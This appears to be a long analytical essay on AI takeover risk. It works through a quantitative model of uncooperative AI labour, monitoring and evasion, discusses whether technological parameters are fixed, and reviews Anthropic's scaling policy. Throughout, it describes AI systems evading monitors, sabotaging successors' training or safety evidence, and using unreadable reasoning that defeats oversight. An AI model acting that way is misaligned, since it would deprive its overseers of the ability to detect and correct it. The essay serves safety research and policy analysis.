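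Observed misbehaviour helps to distinguish the runs that end well from those that end badly. When AI labour matches human labour, 60% of the runs with observed misbehaviour at or below today's level go on to end well, compared with 29% of the runs above that level. Once AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79% and 22%. But for every run that ends well, there is one that ends badly in which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's level indefinitely, so no one can conclude from a clean record that a developer is safe.

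### Rescues by luck and rescues by action

EleutherAI next asks which single change would bring the central path below 10%. It groups the answers by whether the world turns out to be easier than expected or somebody does more.

| Change | Amount needed | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lower leakage | About half the central estimate | Luck |
| Weaker self-propagation | Below 0.7 | Luck |
| Natural advantage for monitoring | About 3 times | Luck |
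| More monitoring | About 3 times | Action |
| Faster fixing | About 6 times | Action |

Starting with less misbehaviour, reducing leakage from human labour, or having people who are better at monitoring does not help in the long run, because human labour shrinks towards nothing as a proportion of the total and the path converges to the same 25%. An actor can make these changes today, but they have little total effect in the model. In reality, a better start might allow time to change something else.

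Developers could deliberately reduce leakage by training systems more carefully. EleutherAI treats lower leakage mainly as luck because it thinks monitoring and fixing already capture most such interventions. Reaching the self-propagation figure would take a lot of luck. That figure lies outside the range of 0.85 to 1.35 used in the random runs, so none of those runs could have ended well through that change alone.

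Developers can fix only the problems they have found, which limits how much fixing can help. In the equations, as $r$ becomes very large, $r/(1+r)$ approaches 1, the point at which every documented problem gets fixed. Even then, observability is limited, and the uncooperative share settles at about 8%, only just under the danger line. More monitoring works better because it lets developers find more problems to fix.

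The threefold and sixfold figures refer to output, and increasing output that much may take far more than three or six times the spending. Elsewhere in the post, EleutherAI finds it plausible that research output grows roughly with the square root of investment. Three times the monitoring would then take nine times the spending, and six times the fixing would take thirty-six times. The post summarises its result as a case for "around a three-fold increase in safety investment", but that holds only if output rises in proportion to spending.

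### Effort and luck in the same parameters

The 3 in the monitoring row appears under both luck and action because both changes raise $m$, the productivity of monitoring, which affects the long-run result only through $c$ and $a$. Whether companies triple their effort or misbehaviour turns out to be three times easier to detect than expected, monitoring produces three times as much coverage for each unit of passive opacity and of evasion. Both $c$ and $a$ therefore fall to a third of their previous values, to $c = 0.33$ and $a = 0.67$, and the share settles at about 10%.

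Both $a$ and $c$ have to fall. EleutherAI lists an evasion advantage ($a$) below 0.7 as the lucky case, but if $a$ drops to 0.7 while $c$ stays at 1, the share settles at about 19%. Monitoring must also get better at keeping up with systems that grow more complex without any intent to hide.

Suppose a company's audits go well for two years, and its managers want to know whether their monitoring programme caused the good results or their systems were easy to monitor all along. From the rates of misbehaviour and detection, they can learn at most the product $m = \text{effort} \times \text{ease}$. If $m = 3$, they could be making three times the ordinary effort in an ordinary world, or ordinary effort in a world where monitoring is three times as easy.

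The distinction matters much more for everyone else than for this company, whose $m$ halves in both cases if it halves its effort. A rival with an ordinary monitoring budget is also fairly safe in an easy world, but in an ordinary world it is on the path to 25%. In that case, a government that took the first company's good record as evidence about the technology would wrongly leave the rival alone.

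EleutherAI wants developers to preserve old models, their working environments and the tools used to audit them, so that auditors can later re-examine the models with better tools. If successive tools find more misbehaviour in an old model until the results level off, the final figure is close to the true rate, and comparing it with the original audit shows how much the developer missed. This would replace the assumed observability of 50% with a measurement. To divide $m$ into effort and ease, researchers would also need to know what each company spent on monitoring, and to compare companies that spent different amounts on similar systems.

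### Adding companies to the model

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated introduction to the model, suggests that even a simple model can help people tell effective interventions from ineffective ones. The equations can show which quantities affect the result but not who can change them, because the model has one pool of AI labour and one level of monitoring for the whole world. An intervention such as tripling the monitoring therefore doesn't specify who would carry it out.

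The equations still give a rough answer if an analyst adds the companies by hand. The calculations that follow are not EleutherAI's. Suppose one company has 30% of all AI labour and triples its monitoring, while the others carry on as before. If all the companies pool their tools, total monitoring rises to

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.6$$

times its old level. Dividing $c$ and $a$ by 1.6 gives a long-run uncooperative share of about 15%. If the company keeps its tools to itself, its own share settles at about 10% and everyone else's stays at 25%, for an average of $0.3 \times 9.7 + 0.7 \times 25.1$, or about 20%.

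| What happens to the extra monitoring | The company's share | Other companies' share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The company keeps it | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| The companies pool it | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| The tools work equally well everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Pooling leaves the company worse off than keeping its tools to itself would, because the calculation spreads a fixed amount of coverage over everyone's systems. That assumption fits monitoring that takes new work for each system, such as investigating suspicious behaviour in a particular company's code. But if a software detector built at one company works just as well on every other company's systems, copying it takes nothing away from its maker, and everyone reaches 10%. Real tools probably fall somewhere between these cases, so it would be useful to measure how well detectors transfer between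 companies' systems.

Other companies may also respond to receiving the pooled tools by cutting their own monitoring. If they cut it by a third, total monitoring falls from 1.6 to about 1.37 times the old level, and the share settles at about 17% instead of 15%. They would have to cut it by about 86% to undo the improvement entirely. Free-riding is therefore a smaller problem here than racing was in the two-developer example, at least as long as the others don't use what they save to increase their share of AI labour.

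The company still cannot reach the danger line alone. With pooling, it would have to raise its monitoring to about seven times the current level to get the world below 10%. Without pooling, the average would still be about 18% even if the company removed all uncooperative labour from its own systems. The average may also be the wrong measure, because if a takeover could start at any one company, the 25% at each of the others would be more worrying than an average of 20% suggests.

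The separate-tools case assumes that each company's AI systems build only that company's later systems. In practice, developers train on public text and code that other companies' systems helped to write, and uncooperative traits might spread that way. If they do, the company's 10% is too optimistic.

### Why takeoff speed cancels

Takeoff speed is how fast AI labour grows. Many proposals for reducing takeover risk involve slowing it down, but in this model slowing down changes only the dates. Write $A$ for total AI labour, $A_u$ for the uncooperative part and $F_u$ for new uncooperative production, which is $(1-X)G$ in the equations above. Leaving out the turnover rate, let both grow in proportion to a common pace $\Lambda$:

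$$\frac{dA_u}{dt} = \Lambda A F_u, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \Lambda A F$$

The uncooperative share is $q = A_u/A$, so it changes over calendar time at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \Lambda\,(F_u - qF)$$

The model's clock is $\sigma = \log(A/A_0)$, where $A_0$ is the starting amount of AI labour, and it advances at the rate $\Lambda F$. Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\frac{dq}{d\sigma} = \frac{\Lambda(F_u - qF)}{\Lambda F} = \frac{F_u}{F} - q$$

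The pace, $\Lambda$, no longer appears in the result. If it halves, uncooperative labour, monitoring, evasion and fixing all slow down together, and the world takes twice as long to reach the same 25%.

This follows from assuming that safety work speeds up or slows down with automation. EleutherAI points out that a term tied to calendar time would not cancel, and the fix rate may well be such a term. EleutherAI calculated $r$ by dividing an automation doubling time of 5 months by the roughly 4 months that known misbehaviour takes to halve. Slower growth in AI labour would lengthen those 4 months if they reflect how quickly AI labour produces fixes, but not if they reflect how long engineers need to investigate a problem, retrain a system and test it.

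In the calendar-time case, stretching the doubling time from 5 to 10 months doubles $r$ to 2.54, and the share settles at about 15%. If monitoring also runs on calendar time, the same slowdown halves $c$, and the share settles at 8% or 9%, depending on whether uncooperative AI can use the extra months to improve its evasion. The value of a slowdown therefore depends on how much safety work runs on calendar time. If none does, a slowdown doesn't help. If only fixing does, a slowdown lowers the share but leaves it above the danger line. If monitoring does too, the share falls below the line. The five model reports behind $r$ don't show which case holds, because they don't compare fast and slow periods of automation.

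EleutherAI itself treats a slowdown as useful when it applies the model to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company discovers that its most advanced AI system is working against it. It sets leakage at 0.9 and finds that developers would need about 30 times as much monitoring and fixing to hold the uncooperative share near 10%. EleutherAI estimates that the company in the scenario slows AI progress to a tenth of its earlier pace and multiplies safety investment by ten. Together, these changes would provide roughly the required increase if the slowdown counts in full and the investment counts by its square root, since $10 \times \sqrt{10}$ is about 32. The slowdown can contribute a factor of ten only if safety work continues while automation slows.

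*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* gives a further reason to doubt that everything moves at the same pace: it reviews evidence that automated research is likely to speed up work on capabilities much more than work on alignment. Whether slowing down would help depends on the reason for the gap. If AI systems are worse at safety research than at capabilities research, slowing both leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If safety research is held up by the need for human judgement or long experiments, slowing automation gives it time to catch up.

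Slowing down also gives institutions more time to respond. The central path crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour, and at half the speed it would cross after about 2.8 years. A government that needed two years to pass a law could act before the crossing only at the slower speed. The model cannot capture this benefit because it holds policy constant.

### What the equations leave out

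The model assumes that policy stays constant, and this limitation most affects how to read the 25%. A company that found misbehaviour in 8.5% of its AI-development tasks would probably move staff and computing power from building AI to checking it. The model leaves out such responses, so the 25% describes what would happen if nobody reacted. EleutherAI does not offer it as an all-things-considered forecast. The model also becomes less reliable as the uncooperative share rises, because a large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one directly, and the equations leave out that possibility.

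The estimate could be far too high because the calibration counts all misbehaviour as self-propagating, meaning that it can spread to later systems. Most misbehaviour today ends with the task in which it occurs, but EleutherAI expects this to change, and the assumption is a crude allowance for that. If only a tenth of misbehaviour can spread, the uncooperative share settles at around 1.5%, and the case for tripling the monitoring mostly disappears.

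Variation in self-propagation has the opposite effect. The uncooperative traits that spread best will make up more of each new generation, so the average rate of self-propagation should rise over time. It may also jump when a system discovers a new way to pass on its behaviour. A temporary surge in uncooperative labour can do permanent damage, while a lull adds little lasting safety. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation vary over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the swings.

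The equations also assume developers never mistake cooperative work for uncooperative work. Real monitors raise false alarms, and a company that tripled its monitoring would have to investigate them or throw away good work. The model omits the effects of false alarms and the cost of monitoring and fixing, so an analyst cannot use it alone to calculate how much any actor can change.

False alarms also complicate the model's one successful test. The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same systems, and Anthropic's model reports tend to show higher misbehaviour scores for the same system in later audits. But from one report to the next, Anthropic changed both the audit tool and the AI judge that scores the results. A judge that had become stricter, or more prone to false alarms, would produce the same pattern. The scores also haven't levelled off, so nobody can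 yet use them to estimate how much misbehaviour the first audits missed.

In the model, leakage stays constant however capable the AI systems become. EleutherAI acknowledges that it could plausibly rise, because an AI system told to increase a company's market share has more occasions to break a rule than one told to pass a set of tests. In *AI 2027*, leakage rises sharply, then falls after an alignment breakthrough. EleutherAI thinks leakage changes too little in its own model and too much in *AI 2027*.

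## Technological parameters and how fixed they are

Modellers hold leakage constant partly for convenience. Strategy analysts often do the same with alignment difficulty, takeoff speed, the balance between attack and defence, and the computing power a dangerous capability requires. All four depend partly on facts that nobody can change and partly on choices.

The history of the atomic bomb shows both what people could change about a technology and what they could not. A nuclear cross section measures how likely a particle is to react with an atomic nucleus. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) opens with the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that all the committees and plans behind the bomb would have come to nothing if a few cross sections had differed by a factor of two. No government could change a cross section, but physicists could decide who learned about their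 measurements. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes how Leo Szilard and others kept nuclear results from helping Germany in the 1940s. Journals checked the results and recorded who had found them first, but held back the details.

For planning purposes, a quantity is fixed for an actor over a given period if the actor can't change it enough in that time to affect what the actor should do. The same quantity can be fixed over one year but changeable over ten.

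### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty, the work $D(d, K)$ needed to align an advanced AI system, depends on the system's design $d$ and the known alignment methods $K$. The function $D$ is a fact about the technology, but developers choose $d$, and researchers can reduce the work by adding to $K$. Alignment difficulty therefore has a single value only for a given design and set of methods.

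The Anthropic and OpenAI measurements behind EleutherAI's model suggest that developers are making known kinds of misbehaviour rarer. But success with current systems may not carry over to systems that are better at hiding what they do. The International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that the evidence was insufficient, so $D$ could still be small or enormous for the systems that matter most.

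### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed depends on how much effort goes into AI research and on how much progress each unit of effort produces. It would be fixed only if nobody could change the effort. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for research. Halving the computing power then slows progress by 29%, and halving the pace requires cutting the computing power to a quarter. Companies decide how much computing power to use, but the square-root relationship is a technological parameter.

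OpenAI's surge in computing power for internal AI coding and its later pause show that managers can both raise and lower effort. To estimate the exponent, an analyst would also need to know how much progress changed as a result, which neither event shows.

Skilled researchers may be scarcer than computing power. Drago's *Technocalvinism* notes that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher a billion dollars, then added half a billion after he refused. The offer shows how much Meta valued him, but it doesn't show how much AI progress would slow without him. If AI systems take over more of the research, any one person's departure will matter less.

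Even an actor that can change takeoff speed may not reduce risk by doing so, because takeoff speed cancels out of EleutherAI's model unless some safety work progresses with calendar time.

### The balance between attack and defence

The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to cause a harm with the resources needed to prevent it. It would be fixed if attackers and defenders always got new tools at the same time and nobody could change how quickly either side adopted them.

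Suppose an AI company builds a tool that finds flaws in software. Attackers need 10 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, and defenders need 60 days to install a fix. If everyone gets the tool on the same day, systems are exposed for 50 days. If the company gives the same tool to defenders 50 days early, the fixes are in place by the time attackers are ready. As Drago argues, nothing in principle requires offensive cyber technologies to arrive before defensive ones.

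Law can also delay defenders. Grace notes that from the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The absence of a vaccine was therefore partly due to regulation as well as biology.

OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face in 2026, which shows that AI agents can break into a real company. The incident is weak evidence about the overall balance between attack and defence, because we can't tell from one successful attack how many others failed or how cheaply the company could have prevented this one. EleutherAI's evasion advantage, $a$, also measures attack against defence, and its central value of 2 is a guess.

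### The computing power needed for dangerous capability

Many proposals for governing AI assume that dangerous systems will need large, visible collections of chips. Kembery calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and argues that it may not last. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. He cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 13 months. If the requirement starts at $C_0$ and halves every $h$ months, then after $t$ months it is

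$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

| Halving time | Requirement after one year | Requirement after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 months | 21% of today's | One 6.5-millionth |
| 8.4 months | 37% | One 20,000th |
| 13 months | 53% | One 600th |
| 16.8 months (half the central pace) | 61% | One 140th |

The ten-year column extrapolates a long way from a short trend. The estimate dates from 2024 or earlier, and Kembery warns that progress may hit an unknown ceiling. Progress could also speed up if AI systems become good at improving algorithms. But this requirement would be fixed only if algorithmic progress stopped altogether.

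Suppose a law covers every training run above a certain amount of computing power, and a dangerous capability currently needs ten times that amount. If the requirement falls at the central estimated pace, developers could produce the capability without triggering the law after about 28 months.

Slowing the spread of efficient methods barely changes the requirement within a year, but halving the pace for ten years would leave it about 140 times higher than otherwise. Lowering the requirement is much easier. A company that publishes the weights of a capable model (the numbers that training produced) spares everyone else the cost of training it, and cannot take the weights back.

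The four quantities differ in who could move them and how soon.

| Quantity | Within one year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | A company can choose a design that is easier to align | Funders and companies can build up better methods |
| Takeoff speed | A company can change its own research effort, and a government can restrict the companies under its authority | Several governments can limit the effort of all the leading companies |
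| Attack and defence | A company can give defenders its tools first | Governments and software makers can replace insecure systems, and regulators can approve defences faster |
| Computing power needed | A company can lower it by publishing weights, but hardly anyone can raise it | Researchers and publishers can change how quickly efficient methods spread |

### The case that the path is settled

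If technology develops along a path that nobody can alter, most of this table is too optimistic. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this view on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now.

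Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones, which limits the order in which they can arrive. Once the prerequisites exist, several people often make the same discovery independently, and societies with no contact arrive at similar technologies. They argue that people can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, but can only delay one that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They think AI that replaces workers will offer such an advantage. Someone still has to be in the room to use a better vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

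The political scientist Allan Dafoe described how competition might produce this result in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. An old argument against determinism holds that technology only gives societies new options. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition then forces societies to take them. When one group adopts a useful technology, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. On this account, an agreement that reduced the competition would also weaken the determinism.

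### Testing the historical examples

Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. If any one of these inventors had given up, the world would probably have had the technology at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues are right that near-simultaneous invention is common, which is good evidence that a single actor has little influence over whether a widely sought technology arrives.

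A technological parameter that one actor can barely change may still change a lot if several actors act together. Suppose ten teams are independently seeking a discovery. Each has a constant chance of success over time and would need ten years on average if it worked alone. With all ten working, the first success comes after one year on average. If one team quits, the average wait grows by about six weeks, but if all ten halve their effort, it grows by a year.

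Examples of simultaneous discovery also leave out the technologies that people were slow to pursue. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Penicillin was eventually developed, so the case fits Mechanize's claim that people can delay a valuable technology but not prevent it. But an eleven-year delay could determine whether a plan to prevent AI takeover has a working safety method.

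Dafoe argues that determinist and non-determinist accounts of technology can both be right at different scales. Competition may remove most of the variation in how technology develops over centuries and across the whole world, but much of it remains over a few years at a few companies, which is the scale of most decisions about AI risk.

The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is less convincing than the simultaneous discoveries. Barnett and colleagues note that both peoples had irrigation, cities built on grids, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies, after more than 10,000 years apart. They also list the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently, but Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys and not on carts. He rejects the usual explanation, a lack of suitable animals, because people can push carts and wheelbarrows. Still,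 the Aztecs could do without useful technologies only until a better-armed rival crossed the ocean, as Dafoe's account would predict.

The failed bans in the Mechanize essay mostly concern things that are easy to copy. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet. A trained AI model is also a file that people can copy, but training a leading one takes a large collection of chips, which is harder to hide than a design. If the computing power needed for training keeps falling, the comparison with encryption will become more accurate.

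Both sides cite nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built and stockpiled them despite efforts to stop their spread. Grace lists them among the technologies that people have slowed down, and calls non-proliferation an impressive piece of coordination. Restraint did not stop nuclear weapons from being developed, but most countries still do not have them. Similar restraint on AI would help a lot if takeover risk grows with the number of developers who have dangerous systems, and much less if the first such system is likely to cause a takeover.

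Human cloning is the hardest example for Mechanize to explain. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. That is a fair reason not to expect AI to follow the same course. But the answer also illustrates Drago's complaint that determinists can say of any technology people have forgone that it wasn't advantageous enough, which would make their claim impossible to test. Determinists could meet this complaint by naming in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage and how soon people will adopt them.

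### When the incentives depend on the danger

Mechanize's argument relies on economic incentives to build AI, but those incentives depend partly on how dangerous the AI would be to its builders. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. The average payoffs to a player are:

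| | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so they could settle on both building or on neither building. If we replace the 50% with a probability $p$, a player who builds alone gets $9 - 20p$ on average, which is more than 0 only if $p$ is below 45%. Against an opponent who builds, building gives $-1 - 10p$, which is better than $-10$ only if $p$ is below 90%. Below 45%, both players build regardless of what the other does, as Mechanize would expect. Above 90%, neither builds. In between, each builds only if it expects the other to.

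Grace invented the payoffs, so the thresholds are not estimates for AI. Real developers may also underestimate $p$, or care more about the prize than about the disaster. Because the players act on what they believe $p$ to be, good evidence that alignment is hard could change whether companies race, even though it would not make alignment easier.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that Mechanize's argument ignores that humanity's capacity to act together could change. He grants that humanity is poorly coordinated today but thinks the trend is towards more deliberate collective action. Even if he is wrong about the trend, an analyst should not treat the present level of coordination as fixed by technology.

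Mechanize welcomes the result it considers inevitable, though someone can accept determinism without sharing that view. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, warns that once governments no longer depend on their citizens' labour, nothing guarantees those citizens good lives.

### Changing the order of arrival

Even if nobody can prevent a dangerous technology, people may be able to develop a protection against it first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones "differential technological development". A protective technology can make the dangerous one safer, defend against it, or replace it (Sandbrink et al., 2022).

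Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive after $t_d$ years and a protection against it after $t_p$ years, and that each year in between carries a probability $h$ of catastrophe. If the protection arrives later, the risk is

$$1 - (1-h)^{\,t_p - t_d}$$

If $h = 10\%$, the danger arrives in 3 years and the protection arrives in 8, the risk is 41%. Delaying the danger by one year reduces the risk to 34%. Bringing the protection forward by three years reduces it to 19%. Delaying both by two years leaves it at 41%, so a general slowdown helps here only if it delays the danger more than the protection.

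Renewable energy is Drago's main historical example. Governments and investors supported it while it was still uncompetitive, and it became a real alternative to fossil fuels. He acknowledges that there was a long gap between industrialisation and catastrophic climate change, and that AI may leave much less time. Drago co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, so he has a stake in the argument, as does Mechanize, which recruits engineers to automate jobs. Still, the renewables example is evidence against the idea that the cheapest technology at a given moment must win, because the cost of renewables depended partly on earlier investment.

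Differential development is compatible with much of what Mechanize claims, because Barnett and colleagues say only that technologies arrive in "roughly" the same order. Over the whole of history, a swap between two inventions five years apart would be a small exception to this pattern, but in the example above it would remove the risk entirely.

AI developers can choose how their systems reason. Many current systems write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another AI system can read the steps and look for signs of deception. Developers could instead build systems that pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can carry up to 64,000. If systems can make good use of that capacity, this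 design may be faster or more capable, but its intermediate steps would be unreadable.

Companies choose which design to build, but how much of an advantage unreadable reasoning has over readable reasoning is a fact about the technology. A company can keep its models' reasoning readable on its own if doing so shortens its lead by a few weeks, but it may need its rivals to do the same if it would lose a year. Research into readable designs could shrink the advantage.

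The choice could greatly affect the outcome in EleutherAI's model. If unreadable reasoning made monitoring half as productive, the relative passive opacity, $c$, would rise from 1 to 2 and the evasion advantage, $a$, from 2 to 4. With the other central values unchanged, the uncooperative share would rise towards 100% instead of settling at 25%.

That calculation assumes that a system's written steps reflect how it reached its answer. They may not, and training systems to produce harmless-looking steps could make the steps less accurate. Developers who want the benefit of a readable design therefore also have to make sure that what the system writes continues to reflect what it does.

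### Two sorting errors

An analyst can mistake a choice for a fact. If the analyst assumes that unreadable reasoning is inevitable, no plan will include keeping reasoning readable, even if that would take little effort. The loss is the difference in value between the best option overall and the best option the analyst still considers. This error is hard to notice afterwards because nobody tries the missing option to see whether it works. The mistaken assumption can also bring about the outcome it predicts. In Grace's game at 50%, two players who each assume the other will build will both build, although both would do better if neither did.

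Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk often make this mistake by treating any nonzero force as unlimited. They count a delay as no delay if it cannot last forever, and a regulation as worthless if it cannot stop every dangerous project.

The opposite mistake is to think an actor can change a parameter that is in fact fixed. A government might spend years enforcing a limit on computing power after better algorithms have made small, hidden training runs dangerous. It would waste money and time it could have spent on something that worked, and might neglect other defences because it felt safe. This mistake is usually easier to detect because the effort fails visibly, but the failure may come too late for the government to do anything about it.

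An analyst can act without knowing whether a quantity can be changed. Suppose a funder can spend its budget on better monitoring, which would lower takeover risk by 2 percentage points, or on keeping AI reasoning readable across the industry, which would lower it by 10 points if that is possible and by nothing otherwise. The second option has the larger expected reduction in risk if the chance that it is possible is above 20%.

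A trial could justify spending something at much lower odds. Suppose a tenth of the budget would pay for a trial that reliably shows whether readable reasoning can compete, and that the benefits of each option scale with the money spent on it. If the chance of success is 10%, running the trial and then putting the rest of the budget into the better option lowers risk by 2.52 points on average:

$$0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 1.8 = 2.52$$

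The trial remains worthwhile until the chance of success falls below about 3%.

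## What one AI company can change alone

An AI company can pay for a trial of readable reasoning, or test its systems for longer before release, without asking anyone. It still has to decide which of these steps to take if its rivals take none. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its answer in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions presented some of those recommendations as the company's own commitments.

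This split resembles the one between levers and coordination-dependent quantities, except that here an actor is sorting its own options. Anthropic has a stake in the result, because if it classes an expensive precaution as something for the whole industry, it no longer has to take that precaution alone.

### The two lists

The policy is voluntary and concerns catastrophic risks. It has four thresholds, each with a company plan and an industry recommendation. This is how they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July:

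| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections, such as filters on dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend the protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers too |
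| AI systems have enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, how the company monitors them, and the remaining risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams | Research stronger security, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment, and publish the findings | Make strong arguments covering outside attackers, the company's own staff, and AI systems with dangerous goals |

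The last two thresholds are the most directly relevant to takeover. Anthropic's main example of sabotage is an AI system inside an AI company that manipulates its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. EleutherAI's model is about much the same danger.

Anthropic's own column mostly lists efforts, while the industry column mostly lists results. A company can decide to log all its AI development, but it can't guarantee that its systems will be free of dangerous goals. Even with no rivals, it might fail to make the recommended argument because alignment was too hard. The industry column therefore mixes quantities that depend on the technology with quantities that depend on coordination between companies. It also includes some measures that a company can take without its rivals' help. For example, Anthropic recommends internal controls strong enough to stop a company's own chief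 executive from misusing its AI systems.

The plans also differ in how firmly they bind the company. Anthropic requires itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. But Anthropic describes the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic has done a good deal of what it planned. Its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) records that it had launched its planned security research projects by April. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a section on unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders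 the company pays to look for such weaknesses.

These are good examples of levers, though Anthropic set the goals and judged the results itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, questioned the methods behind the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

A company could succeed at the items on this list and still leave much of the world's risk unchanged. In the extension of EleutherAI's model above, a company that tripled its monitoring without sharing its tools did not make the other companies' systems any safer.

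### When Anthropic promises to delay

An appendix to the policy contains promises that depend on what competitors do. Most apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the fourth threshold in the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer has a significant lead |
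| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

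The first promise commits the company to using up a lead, and the second commits it to keeping up with careful rivals. Neither applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is what people usually have in mind when they worry about a race.

The second promise is also fragile, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If four relevant competitors each independently have an 80% chance of showing that their safeguards are strong, the chance that all four do so is only 41%.

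Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Competitors may be using their most advanced models only internally, so even a company that is ahead may not have clear evidence that it is.

### The reasons for the split

Until 2026, Anthropic described the policy very differently. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low, so the company would have to stop if those measures weren't ready.

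Anthropic's main argument for the change concerns how other developers would respond. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. The world could end up less safe. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic accepts that the direct effect of its pause would reduce risk, but fears that the effect through responses would increase risk by more. It said in February that this situation had not yet arisen.

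Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It had expected that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, though the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments have also moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness.

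Anthropic also argued that a company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Its example is RAND's Security Level 5, a standard for stopping the most capable state attackers from stealing a model. RAND considers this level currently impossible and thinks that achieving it will probably require help from the national security community. But Anthropic recommends that the industry meet roughly Security Level 4, one level lower, and the difficulty of Level 5 doesn't show that a company can't reach Level 4 alone. A company might be able to reach it, but only by slowing down more than it is willing to.

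Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, thinks that meeting the old policy's later security requirements in time would have required Anthropic to slow down drastically, perhaps for years. He doesn't think it should do that while its competitors carry on. He expects some of them to treat a pause as an opportunity to catch up, and expects it to help them raise money and recruit staff. He accepts that a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

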